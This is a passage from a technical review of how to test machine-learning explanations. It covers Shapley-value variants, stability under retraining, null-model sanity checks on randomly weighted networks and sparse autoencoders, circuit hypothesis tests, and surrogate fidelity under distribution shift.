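For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. Then they fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by mean absolute observational value recovered more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did. If the Lasso drops a gene that matters and picks a correlated one instead, a faithful explanation of the Lasso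 gives the dropped gene no credit. Observational values spread credit across correlated genes, which is legitimate here because a biologist choosing genes to test in the laboratory doesn't care about the quirks of one model.

An explanation that is "true to the data" can still be wrong about the world. If the outcome in the world depends only on $x_1$, the 0.36 for $x_2$ is misleading about the world as well as the model, because observational values follow correlations. That is acceptable for a list of candidates, but not for a claim about causes. Chen and colleagues also found a faster way to spread the credit, by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours. The explanation can also stay true to the model, because the model itself spreads the credit.

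In a fairness audit, the same value can lead to a correct claim or a false one. Suppose a lender removes race from its model, but other inputs are correlated with race. An observational value can then show that the predictions track race, and Chen and colleagues consider this a use for such values. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to the race column itself. An auditor therefore has to state which claim the value is meant to support.

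Interventional values combine features without regard to correlation, so they query the model on inputs that hardly ever occur, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. In the example with correlation 0.9, $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by more than 2 in fewer than one real case in 100,000, but in about 16% of cases if the analyst draws them separately. If the model behaves strangely on such inputs, that behaviour affects the importances in every repetition. Permutation importance has the same weakness, and averaging over more shuffles doesn't remove it. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether shuffling a feature pushes the model too far outside its data. On gene measurements from prostate cancer, the test flagged three of the gene combinations it examined as likely to have biased importance scores.

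Researchers still disagree about the two versions. Janzing and colleagues consider the observational version a conceptual mistake, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as the standard. A reader who sees only "SHAP importance" therefore can't tell which version the numbers come from.

### When the faithful explanation is the unstable one

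Retraining can produce the opposite problem, in which a correct explanation looks unreliable. Return to the dataset that records height in both centimetres and inches, and rescale the two columns so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical standard normal features. Suppose run A produces the model $f_A=x_1$ and run B produces $f_B=x_2$. The two models make the same prediction for every person in the data. Their mean absolute Shapley values are:

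| Method | Run A: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Run B: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.80, 0 | 0, 0.80 |
| Observational | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40 |

The interventional explanation is right both times, but its top feature changes from run to run. The observational explanation always splits the credit equally, so it is perfectly stable but wrong about what each model uses. In run A it gives $x_1$ 0.40 too little and $x_2$ 0.40 too much. In run B the errors are reversed, so the explanation stays exactly the same even though the model has changed.

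The correct value $\theta$ in the earlier formula now depends on the model, so it no longer cancels when the analyst compares two runs. Real differences between the models therefore lower the stability score, unless biases offset them.

If a clinic starts making typing errors in the inch column, model B's predictions will get worse and model A's won't. The clinic couldn't learn this from a report that splits the importance equally.

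Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. This process can lead a training run to rely on one of two correlated features. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), later trees tend to keep using the feature that an earlier tree happened to split on. Caraker and colleagues measured this effect using trees with a single split each and features correlated at 0.9. The favoured feature appeared in about twice as many splits as the others in its group.

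They also found that resampling did not make the rankings more consistent between retrained models. In simulations at the same correlation, retrained models ranked a pair of correlated features in opposite orders 18.7% of the time. When each model's Shapley values were averaged over bootstrap samples, the figure was 18.8%, because resampling the explained cases doesn't change which feature the model uses. Averaging over 25 separately trained models reduced it to 3.7%.

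Caraker and colleagues prove that such averaging has zero unfaithfulness for interchangeable features, but their definition counts only wrong orderings, and a tie gives no ordering. By that definition, the equal split in the table also has zero unfaithfulness, even though it misstates both models' reliance by 0.40. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting that model's own Shapley values, with a warning about instability, alongside the average.

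Filtering by stability can also discard correct findings. One popular procedure fits a Lasso to many subsamples and keeps only the features it selects most often. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) notes that when several important features are highly correlated, the Lasso may choose a different one each time. The procedure then drops them all because none is selected often enough.

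### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) divides the ways an explanation can fail into four kinds. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some brain regions appeared to respond because the neuroscientists ran many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

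Resampling is designed to find estimation error, which includes variation from limited data, random seeds and settings. It can miss some of this error because a bootstrap sample reuses the rows of the original dataset, so its results centre on the original estimate instead of the truth. An analyst who tests 1,000 irrelevant features at the usual 5% threshold will find about 50 apparent effects, and the strongest of these will tend to reappear in the resamples. Identifying them as false requires new data or a correction for the number of tests.

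Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the model badly. Suppose a model computes $x_1^2+0.5x_2$ from independent standard normal inputs, and an analyst fits a linear surrogate. Large positive and large negative values of $x_1$ both raise the output, so the best linear fit has a slope of 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. With 1,000 inputs, practically every resample will rank $x_2$ first, although $x_1$ accounts for eight ninths of the variance in the output. A fidelity check will reveal the poor fit that resampling misses, because the surrogate reproduces only 11% of the variance.

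*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* recommends checking stability and prediction together. The analyst splits the data many times, derives an explanation from each training part, and tests a predictor built from that explanation on the held-out part. If the explanations are stable but the predictors do badly, that is a sign of bias. But it is often unclear how good the predictions must be, since a predictor that uses a few features will usually do worse than one that uses all of them.

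Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network in which two components, A and B, both copy a yes/no input, and the output is yes if either component says yes. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the behaviour perfectly. A search that always tries A first will return A on every resample, while a search in random order will return each about half the time. Resampling can therefore detect non-identifiability only if something in the procedure varies which circuit is returned. Even then, more precise estimates wouldn't help choose between the circuits, because both fit equally well, so the result should list every explanation that fits.

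The last kind of error is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. One example is reading the 0.36 for $x_2$ as evidence that the model uses $x_2$. Another is claiming that a network computes a concept because the concept can be predicted from its activations, a mistake that comparison with a random network can often expose. A third is presenting an average that describes most cases as if it described all of them. Resampling can't detect any of these errors, because the number may be an accurate estimate of the quantity measured.

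Comparing different methods can expose a bias that they don't all share. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But such disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, or whether the methods measure different things.

Checking a surrogate's predictions against the model's output has limits too. In the first example, a surrogate that uses only $x_2$ reproduces 81% of the variance in the output of a model that never uses $x_2$. With the duplicate height columns, a surrogate that used the wrong column would reproduce all of the variance, so no test on ordinary data could reveal the error.

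## Would the same explanation appear if the model had learned nothing?

Resampling and fidelity checks both examine the trained model. A null-model test also applies the explanation method to networks that lack the learned structure, usually copies of the same architecture with random weights. If the method gives much the same result for those networks, the result can't be evidence of what the model learned.

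The analyst first chooses a score $T$ for the explanation, such as how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output. They then run the whole procedure on the trained network and on $K$ null networks, with the same data and settings. "Whole" includes any searching. An analyst who reports the best of twelve layers for the trained network has to report the best of twelve for each null network too, or the comparison will favour the trained one. The p-value is

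$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k: T_k\ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{K+1},$$

where the count in the numerator is the number of null networks that score at least as high as the trained one. If the trained network were just another draw from the same population, its score would be equally likely to fall at any place among the $K+1$ scores. Suppose it scores 0.81, and 3 of 99 null networks score 0.81 or more. Then $p=4/100=0.04$. If none do, $p$ is 0.01, the minimum with 99 null networks. Nineteen null networks allow a minimum of 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the test is valid for any $K$, and that a small $K$ only makes it coarser and less powerful.

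A small p-value doesn't imply a large difference. If 99 null networks all score between 0.70 and 0.71 and the trained network scores 0.72, $p$ is 0.01, even though a network can score nearly as high without any learning. The report should therefore include the size of the gap as well as the p-value.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the two best-known versions of this comparison in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They tested saliency maps, which are heatmaps for image classifiers, but the reasoning also applies to global explanations.

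In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compared the heatmap at each step with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network memorised more than 95% of the false labels, but its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation looks the same for a network trained on those as for one trained on the real diagnoses, it contains no information about how scans relate to diagnoses.

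"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of a large network for photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then checked whether each method's heatmaps changed. Two methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and GradCAM, which highlights broader regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on their way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM, also failed.

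With integrated gradients, the heatmap still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But the signs were scrambled, so the correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline probably comes from multiplying the method's result by the image, the step that Fel and colleagues suspected.

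Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that involves no trained model. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to the heatmaps from the methods that failed. Most people expect a classifier to rely on an object's outline, so a heatmap that traces the outline looks plausible whatever the network has learned.

The weight test can also detect a method that stores a fixed heatmap for each class, which neither MeGe nor ReCo detected. If the analyst requests the "cat" map before and after randomising the weights, the method returns the same map both times and fails the test.

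### Why a bigger change is not a better score

Many researchers went on to use the weight test to rank methods, assuming that a better explanation changes more when the weights are randomised. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that these rankings conflict with those from another kind of test, in which they blurred the image regions each heatmap ranked highest and recorded how far the network's prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat several gradient-based methods on this second test, but it does worse than those methods under weight randomisation.

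Part of the reason is how researchers measure the change. The structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two heatmaps are, depends on their covariance, which is zero on average for two unrelated patterns of noise. A method that returned fresh noise each time would therefore get close to the best possible score without using the network. Repeating the method on one network would expose this, because the heatmaps would disagree, but it would not expose a deterministic method whose output resembles noise, as gradients in deep networks do.

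Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network intact. We can write the network as $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the untouched lower part and $g$ is the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't depend on a pixel, the output can't either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful heatmap must then give that pixel no importance both before and after randomisation.

Strong signals from $\phi$ also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a bound on how often random weights let a group of weak activations outweigh a group of strong ones. For two groups of equal size, one at least ten times as strong as the other, the bound is about 3%, given that the strong group's contribution is positive. In a network with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer unchanged, randomising a single layer left the outputs for 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original ones. Since the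 model stayed partly the same, the heatmap should have stayed partly the same too.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. That seems right, although their blurring test is also imperfect, because blurred images differ from those the network was trained on.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in two ways in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). The first version averages each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing heatmaps, and randomises the network from the input upwards. Gradient-based methods did worse once averaging had removed their noise. The largest gap between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

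The second version drops similarity altogether and measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes when the whole network is random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the heatmaps from the trained and random networks, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of a heatmap's values. This measure ranks Guided Backpropagation above the gradient methods, the reverse of the 2018 result. But a histogram ignores position, so if randomisation moved every value to a different pixel, the score would be zero even though the heatmap had completely changed. Heatmaps of pure noise, which should rank last, sometimes ranked above real methods. In a separate check of reliability, where 1 is perfect, the original test and its two revised versions all scored between 0.52 and 0.74.

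Hedström and colleagues also report that the explanations from every method they tested changed to some degree, so all the methods pass the yes/no version of the test. Adebayo and colleagues had failed Guided Backpropagation because its explanations hardly changed. Even a yes/no test therefore needs a threshold, fixed in advance, for how much change counts.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

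Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to a global explanation, the dictionary of features that a sparse autoencoder finds. They worked with the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begins by turning each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Heap and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on five versions of each model:

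| Version | Weights and embeddings |
|---|---|
| Trained | The ordinary model |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random numbers with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, but with the trained input and output embeddings |
| Step 0 | The model's actual weights before training began |
| Control | Trained weights, but a new random embedding every time a token appears |

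Training changes the size of the weights, so a trained network might differ from a random one because of weight size alone. Re-randomising the weights at their trained scale controls for this. The step-0 models did differ more from the trained models on some measures than the re-randomised models did.

Heap and colleagues scored a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each feature from passages that activated it. Llama was then given the description and passages with some tokens highlighted, and judged whether the feature was active on those tokens. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect discrimination. Researchers often read a high average as a sign that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

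On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of both versions about equally well by several standard measures. The pattern was the same on two of the smaller models with ten times more training data, and on a third with other dictionary sizes. On the billion-parameter model, a very small dictionary reconstructed the activations clearly worse than a large one, but its descriptions scored about as well.

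Features from the randomised models suggest why. One was active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". A random network has learned nothing about papers, but it still turns the same token into a similar pattern each time, and an autoencoder can pick that pattern out. The argument is simple for a single layer of weights. If the input is a sparse combination of patterns, $x=Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are active, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

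$$Wx=(WD)z.$$

The patterns have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse list $z$ is the same. Real networks are not linear, but Heap and colleagues saw similar behaviour in small, random nonlinear networks. In the control, a token has no consistent embedding, so there is no pattern to find.

"Active on the word papers" may thus correctly describe a random network. The high scores may be accurate for that network, but they are not evidence that it learned anything.

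Differences did appear when Heap and colleagues looked beyond the averages. They measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it was generally lower and showed no such rise. Features of the random networks that spread over many tokens usually had poor descriptions, whereas the trained model also had some that were both widely spread and well described.

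Descriptions from small random models scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed as model size increased. Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies that distinguished trained from random networks, one using a one-layer language model and another using models trained on chess games.

An analyst's score should match the claim being tested. To test whether a model has learned abstract concepts, an analyst could count the features that are both widely spread and well described, then compare that with the same count in null networks. They should choose the score before seeing the results, because trying many scores until one separates the model from the null networks would bring back the multiple-testing problem.

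### Which null model answers which question

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small experiment on BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then correlated the main directions of variation in every layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level. This is the original salmon error of running many tests without correcting for their number, and such a correction should remove it.

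Their second result is harder to dismiss. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, predicted the sentiment better than guessing. This probably happened for the same reason the "papers" feature appeared, which is that even a random network's activations retain some information about a review's words. No statistical correction would remove this effect, because the activations do contain that information.

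The formal test compared a trained BERT with 100 random null networks on three tasks. On sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The gap grew in later layers, so a more sensitive test might find a difference. On part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the activations of a small Pythia model. The null networks kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the null networks, so the trained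 layers add something to the embeddings. But the embeddings were learned too, and a comparison with fully random networks would have included their 45% in the learning to be explained.

The choice of null model therefore decides what a positive result means. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several possibilities, which suit different questions:

| Null model | What a difference from it suggests |
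|---|---|
| All weights random | The result needs more than the architecture and the input data |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers random, the rest trained | The result depends on what that block learned |
| Activations of one layer randomly rotated | The result depends on particular neurons, and not only on the distances and angles between activations |
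| Partly trained checkpoint | The result depends on later training |
| Shuffled concept labels | The method isn't simply able to fit any labels |

Some of these controls are useless for some methods. For example, an ordinary linear probe would do equally well on rotated activations, because a rotation preserves everything the probe uses, so the test could never distinguish them from the originals.

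These controls also differ in how much computation they need. Rotating activations takes almost none, and a probe is quick to train. A null test for a sparse autoencoder requires training a new autoencoder for every null network. Randomising parts of the autoencoder instead takes less computation, but this is a control on the autoencoder and its metrics, so it doesn't show what the network learned.

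### Random circuits as the comparison

A circuit can also be compared with random circuits inside the same trained model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses this comparison alongside three stricter tests. These check whether the circuit performs as well as the full model, whether the rest of the model retains any task information once the circuit is disabled, and whether every connection in the circuit is needed.

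These tests covered six published circuits. Two came from networks compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained language models. One of these circuits continues a repeated sequence, one predicts the next variable name in program documentation, one is the "Mary and John" circuit, and one completes "the war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

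| Circuit | Performs like the model | Nothing relevant left outside | No unneeded connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

A pass in the first two columns means only that the test found no evidence of a problem, and a weak test can miss one. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests would miss a real problem. The failures are stronger evidence. For example, about half the connections in the later-year circuit and about a fifth in the Mary-and-John circuit could be removed without making either circuit less faithful.

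The published circuits did better in the comparison with random circuits. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and tested whether the published circuit was more faithful to the model than at least 90% of such circuits. To pass at the 5% level, it had to beat 96 of the 100. The Mary-and-John and later-year circuits passed even against random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The other two passed against random circuits containing 30% of them. A large random circuit can still do badly because it is likely to miss something essential.

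Shi and colleagues also compared the damage from disabling each circuit with the damage from disabling a random one of the same size. Disabling any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than disabling random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the documentation circuit no longer stood out. To disable components, they replaced their activations with those from a similar sentence with the key words changed. Disabling the whole model this way did less damage than disabling only the Mary-and-John or later-year circuit. The pattern disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead, so they concluded that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

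These tests show that the published circuits are special parts of their trained models, but not that the search method would have found nothing in an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work on toy models in which researchers found many incompatible explanations, including for random networks. A full test would therefore also run the circuit search on networks that have learned nothing.

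### Stability needs a null model too

Everything so far also applies to stability scores. Suppose an analyst trains several autoencoders on one model with different random seeds and finds that 90% of the features recur. If 90% also recur when the analyst does this on a network with random weights, the recurrence is not evidence that the model learned those features. It may come from the architecture, the text or the autoencoder.

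*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a typical stability result. The researchers trained an autoencoder with only 15 features five times on one layer of a reasoning model. They paired features from every two runs and counted a pair as matched if its cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, exceeded 0.7. On average, 93.3% matched, which is good evidence that the features aren't accidents of the random seed. But an autoencoder with so few features might also find the same few broad patterns in a network with random weights. Repeating the procedure on such a network would show how much of the 93.3% depends on the model's training.

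*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses a measure that would suit this comparison, the reappearance probability. The researchers choose one autoencoder as an anchor, train $N$ more with other seeds, and estimate for each anchor feature

$$\hat p_i=\frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for feature } i}{N}.$$

An analyst could compute these values for a trained network and for null networks, and compare the whole distributions instead of two averages. The smallest test that can reach $p=0.05$ needs 19 null networks alongside the trained one, which means training 100 autoencoders at five per network.

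A literature search found no study comparing the stability of explanations on trained and null networks. The nearest was *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which compares vision networks with measurements of brain activity. It repeated its random-network control with four seeds and found that the choice of seed mattered less overall than whether the network was trained. This shows that one kind of null result is fairly repeatable, but it concerns how well networks match brains, not how stable their explanations are.

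This comparison would take little compute for feature rankings. Gan and colleagues found unusually stable forest rankings on genetic data. To check them, an analyst could shuffle the outcome labels, retrain the forests and recompute the overlap between rankings. If the overlap were just as high, the stability would not depend on any real link between the genetic data and the outcome.

### A wrong explanation can pass

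Passing a null-model test shows that an explanation depends on what the model learned, but the explanation can still be wrong. For example, a method could rank a model's inputs correctly and then reverse the list, putting the least important feature first. Reversing the rankings from both the trained and random networks leaves the Spearman correlation between them unchanged, so a test based on that correlation passes the reversed method whenever it passes the correct one.

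Biased methods can also pass this test. The observational Shapley values that gave credit to the unused input $x_2$ would generally change if the model had random weights on both inputs, so the method responds to the model even though it is wrong about which inputs the model uses.

Failing this test can also mislead, because a faithful explanation may look similar for a trained network and a random one. If both ignore the plain background of a photograph, for example, the explanation should give the background no importance in either case. Scoring the explanation against the model's behaviour would catch a ranking that puts the least important inputs first. One way to do this is to replace the top-ranked inputs and measure how much the output changes.

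## Does the explanation predict what the model does, on unfamiliar inputs too?

A correct description of a model should help predict its outputs. To test a surrogate, the analyst sets some inputs aside, fits the surrogate to the model's outputs on the rest, and measures its fidelity on the inputs set aside. Testing on the inputs used for fitting would overstate the surrogate's fidelity, because a large enough decision tree can store the model's output for each one.

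As in Craven and Shavlik's test, the explanation has to predict the model's output, not the true label. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) built surrogates for neural networks by adding up one curve per input feature. They scored each explanation against both the network's output and the true outcomes. On data about pneumonia patients, their surrogate and an explanation assembled from Shapley values predicted the true outcomes about equally well, each ranking a random positive case above a random negative one about 82% of the time. The difference between them showed only against the network's output, where the surrogate's typical error was 0.35 and the Shapley-based explanation's was 0.46.

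The two scores can also differ the other way round. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's outputs but accounted for only 67% of the variance in the true costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model fitted directly to the costs. A surrogate meant to describe the network doesn't have to predict the true costs well. But the 8% of the variance in the network's outputs that it misses includes whatever makes the network more accurate than a linear model, so the surrogate can't explain that advantage.

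### A fidelity score needs a baseline

Suppose a bank's model refuses 90% of applicants. A surrogate that refuses everyone agrees with it 90% of the time, without describing how the model decides. A surrogate with 94% fidelity has closed only 40% of the remaining gap:

$$\frac{0.94-0.90}{1-0.90}=0.4$$

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, gives a general version of this calculation:

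$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)}$$

As before, $D_\mu(g,f)$ is the expected disagreement between surrogate and model, and $r$ is the baseline predictor. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the model, 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative value means the surrogate is worse than the baseline. If $D_\mu$ is squared error and the baseline always predicts the model's average output, the skill equals $R^2$, the share of variance reproduced. Unlike $R^2$, a percentage of matching answers doesn't include a comparison with a baseline.

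A more demanding baseline is a simple model fitted to the true labels without access to the network. Two accurate models often agree just because both are often right. In Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease test, the network was right on 84.5% of cases and the tree extracted from it on 81.8%, so both were right on at least 66.3%. They agreed on 94.1%, well above that minimum. But if a tree fitted only to the diagnoses had agreed with the network as often, the 94.1% would be weak evidence that the extracted tree had captured anything particular to this network.

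The score also depends on where the test inputs lie. Burger demonstrates this with local surrogates. He picked 50 points on the decision boundary of a small network, scattered random inputs around each, and fitted a surrogate to the network's outputs there. The average skill was 0.742 over the whole cloud of inputs but only 0.258 close to the point that the surrogate was meant to explain. About 4% of the cloud lies that close, so the poor fit there hardly affects the overall score. If we divide the inputs into regions $A_1,\dots,A_K$, the overall disagreement is a weighted average,

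$$D_\mu(g,f)=\sum_k \mu(A_k)\,D_k(g,f),$$

where $\mu(A_k)$ is the share of test inputs in a region and $D_k$ is the disagreement within it. The same arithmetic holds for a global surrogate. A region that supplies no test inputs adds nothing to the sum, however wrong the surrogate is there. Held-out inputs usually come from the same source as the training data, so they leave out the unfamiliar inputs that the model may meet later.

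### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues made this problem well known with experiments from 2023, published in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict which type of bracket closes next in a string of brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They scored the networks only on closing brackets whose opening bracket came at least ten positions earlier.

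Friedman and colleagues then simplified one attention head, the part of the network that selects which earlier brackets to use. It compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (the key). Researchers often study such lists by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most, or by sorting them into clusters. The team put these simplified lists back into the network and checked whether its predictions stayed the same.

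On bracket patterns from the training data, keeping four of the 32 dimensions left nearly 100% of the predictions unchanged. On new patterns, the original network was still almost always right, but the simplified one often gave different answers. Simplifying by clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who trusted either simplification would have underestimated how accurate the network is on new patterns.

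Another simplification led to the opposite error. The researchers made the head attend only to the earlier bracket with the best match, instead of spreading its attention over several. This version matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than any in training. The original got about 75% of those right, and the simplified version did slightly better. An analyst therefore can't correct for such gaps by assuming that the real model is always more capable than its simplification, or always less.

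The low-dimensional version seems to fail because of the lost detail. The main directions captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which often suffices to find the right match in an easy string. An eight-dimensional version reproduced many of the network's mistakes at familiar depths, but beyond depth ten it made different mistakes. Resampling would probably not have exposed the problem, because another sample of training strings would have much the same main directions.

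Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java and also tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified heads matched the original predictions less often in the new languages. The largest gaps came when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. When they simplified one head that appears to help copy such words, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the new languages.

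Some unfamiliar inputs produced no clear gap, including Java code with deeper nesting and a separate task in which the network had to combine a known verb with other words in new ways. A gap probably appears when the new inputs make the model rely on something that the simplification discarded. Fitting the simplification to some of the new inputs might help, but the simplification could still drop an important feature that varies little. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified one head at a time, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to large language models.

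### Later tests under distribution shift

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created an extreme case. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid, using training strings that all fitted two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires the brackets to pair up in the right order, so it rejects ")(", which the counting rule accepts.

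Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings for which the rules disagree. Some networks applied the counting rule, others applied the nesting rule, and a small group used only the first symbol. A surrogate that counts brackets would therefore have at least 99% fidelity to every network on held-out familiar strings. On the new strings, it would be wrong about nearly every answer from a network that applies the nesting rule. Testing on more strings of the familiar kind would not expose this error, because the two rules agree on all of them.

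On real data, surrogates usually lose only some of their fidelity on unfamiliar inputs. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income distribution, and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate's $R^2$ was about 0.65 both on familiar homes and on the highest-income tenth, but it fell to 0.289 on the lowest-income tenth. The measure may account for part of this drop, because $R^2$ divides the disagreement by the variance of the network's outputs, which can be smaller within one income group. In the highest-income tenth, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did, so its fidelity there was not evidence that the network's predictions were still good.

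Feature dictionaries have the same weakness. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric reason. On any one kind of text, a network's activations lie mostly along a limited set of directions, which a dictionary fitted to that text covers. On other text, such as another language, the network uses partly different directions. In the simplest case, where the activations lie along one line and the dictionary covers a line at an angle $\theta$ to it, the dictionary misses a share $\sin^2\theta$ of the activations' squared length, which is 25% at 30 degrees. For larger sets of directions, Lim and colleagues prove that the avoidable loss grows with the square of the distance between the directions the dictionary covers and those the network uses.

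They also propose a repair that rotates the dictionary towards the new directions without changing which features are active on an input. In tests that switched features off, the rotated dictionary did at least as well as one fully retrained on the new text. But they point out that a feature may no longer mean the same thing, even if it is active on the same inputs. Anyone who named a feature by looking at familiar text should check the name again on the new text.

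An analyst also needs suitable unfamiliar inputs, and generating them at random works badly. Burger added random noise to census records and found that about 73% of the results were physically impossible, such as records with negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between the features didn't help. Real inputs from the new setting, such as another hospital or a later year, avoid this problem. They don't need true labels, because the test compares the surrogate only with the model.

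### Fidelity and stability side by side

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, propose a report that shows both fidelity and stability. Their method ranks the features by mean absolute Shapley value, keeps the highest few, and fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs using only those. The resulting table lists each feature's importance next to its coefficient in the surrogate, so a reader can see whether the feature tends to raise or lower the prediction. Fidelity is the surrogate's $R^2$ against the model. For stability, the researchers draw bootstrap samples of the data, refit the surrogate on each, and compute

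$$\text{stability}=\text{average of }\frac{1}{1+D},\qquad D=\frac{\text{size of the change in the coefficients}}{\text{size of the original coefficients}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the coefficients never change, and a score of 0.5 means that they typically change by as much as their own size. Kim and colleagues applied the method to random forests on seven datasets, including these four:

| Dataset | Fidelity | Stability |
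|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.976 | 0.988 |
| California house prices | 0.777 | 0.641 |
| Concrete strength | 0.596 | 0.892 |
| Bike sharing | 0.400 | 0.887 |

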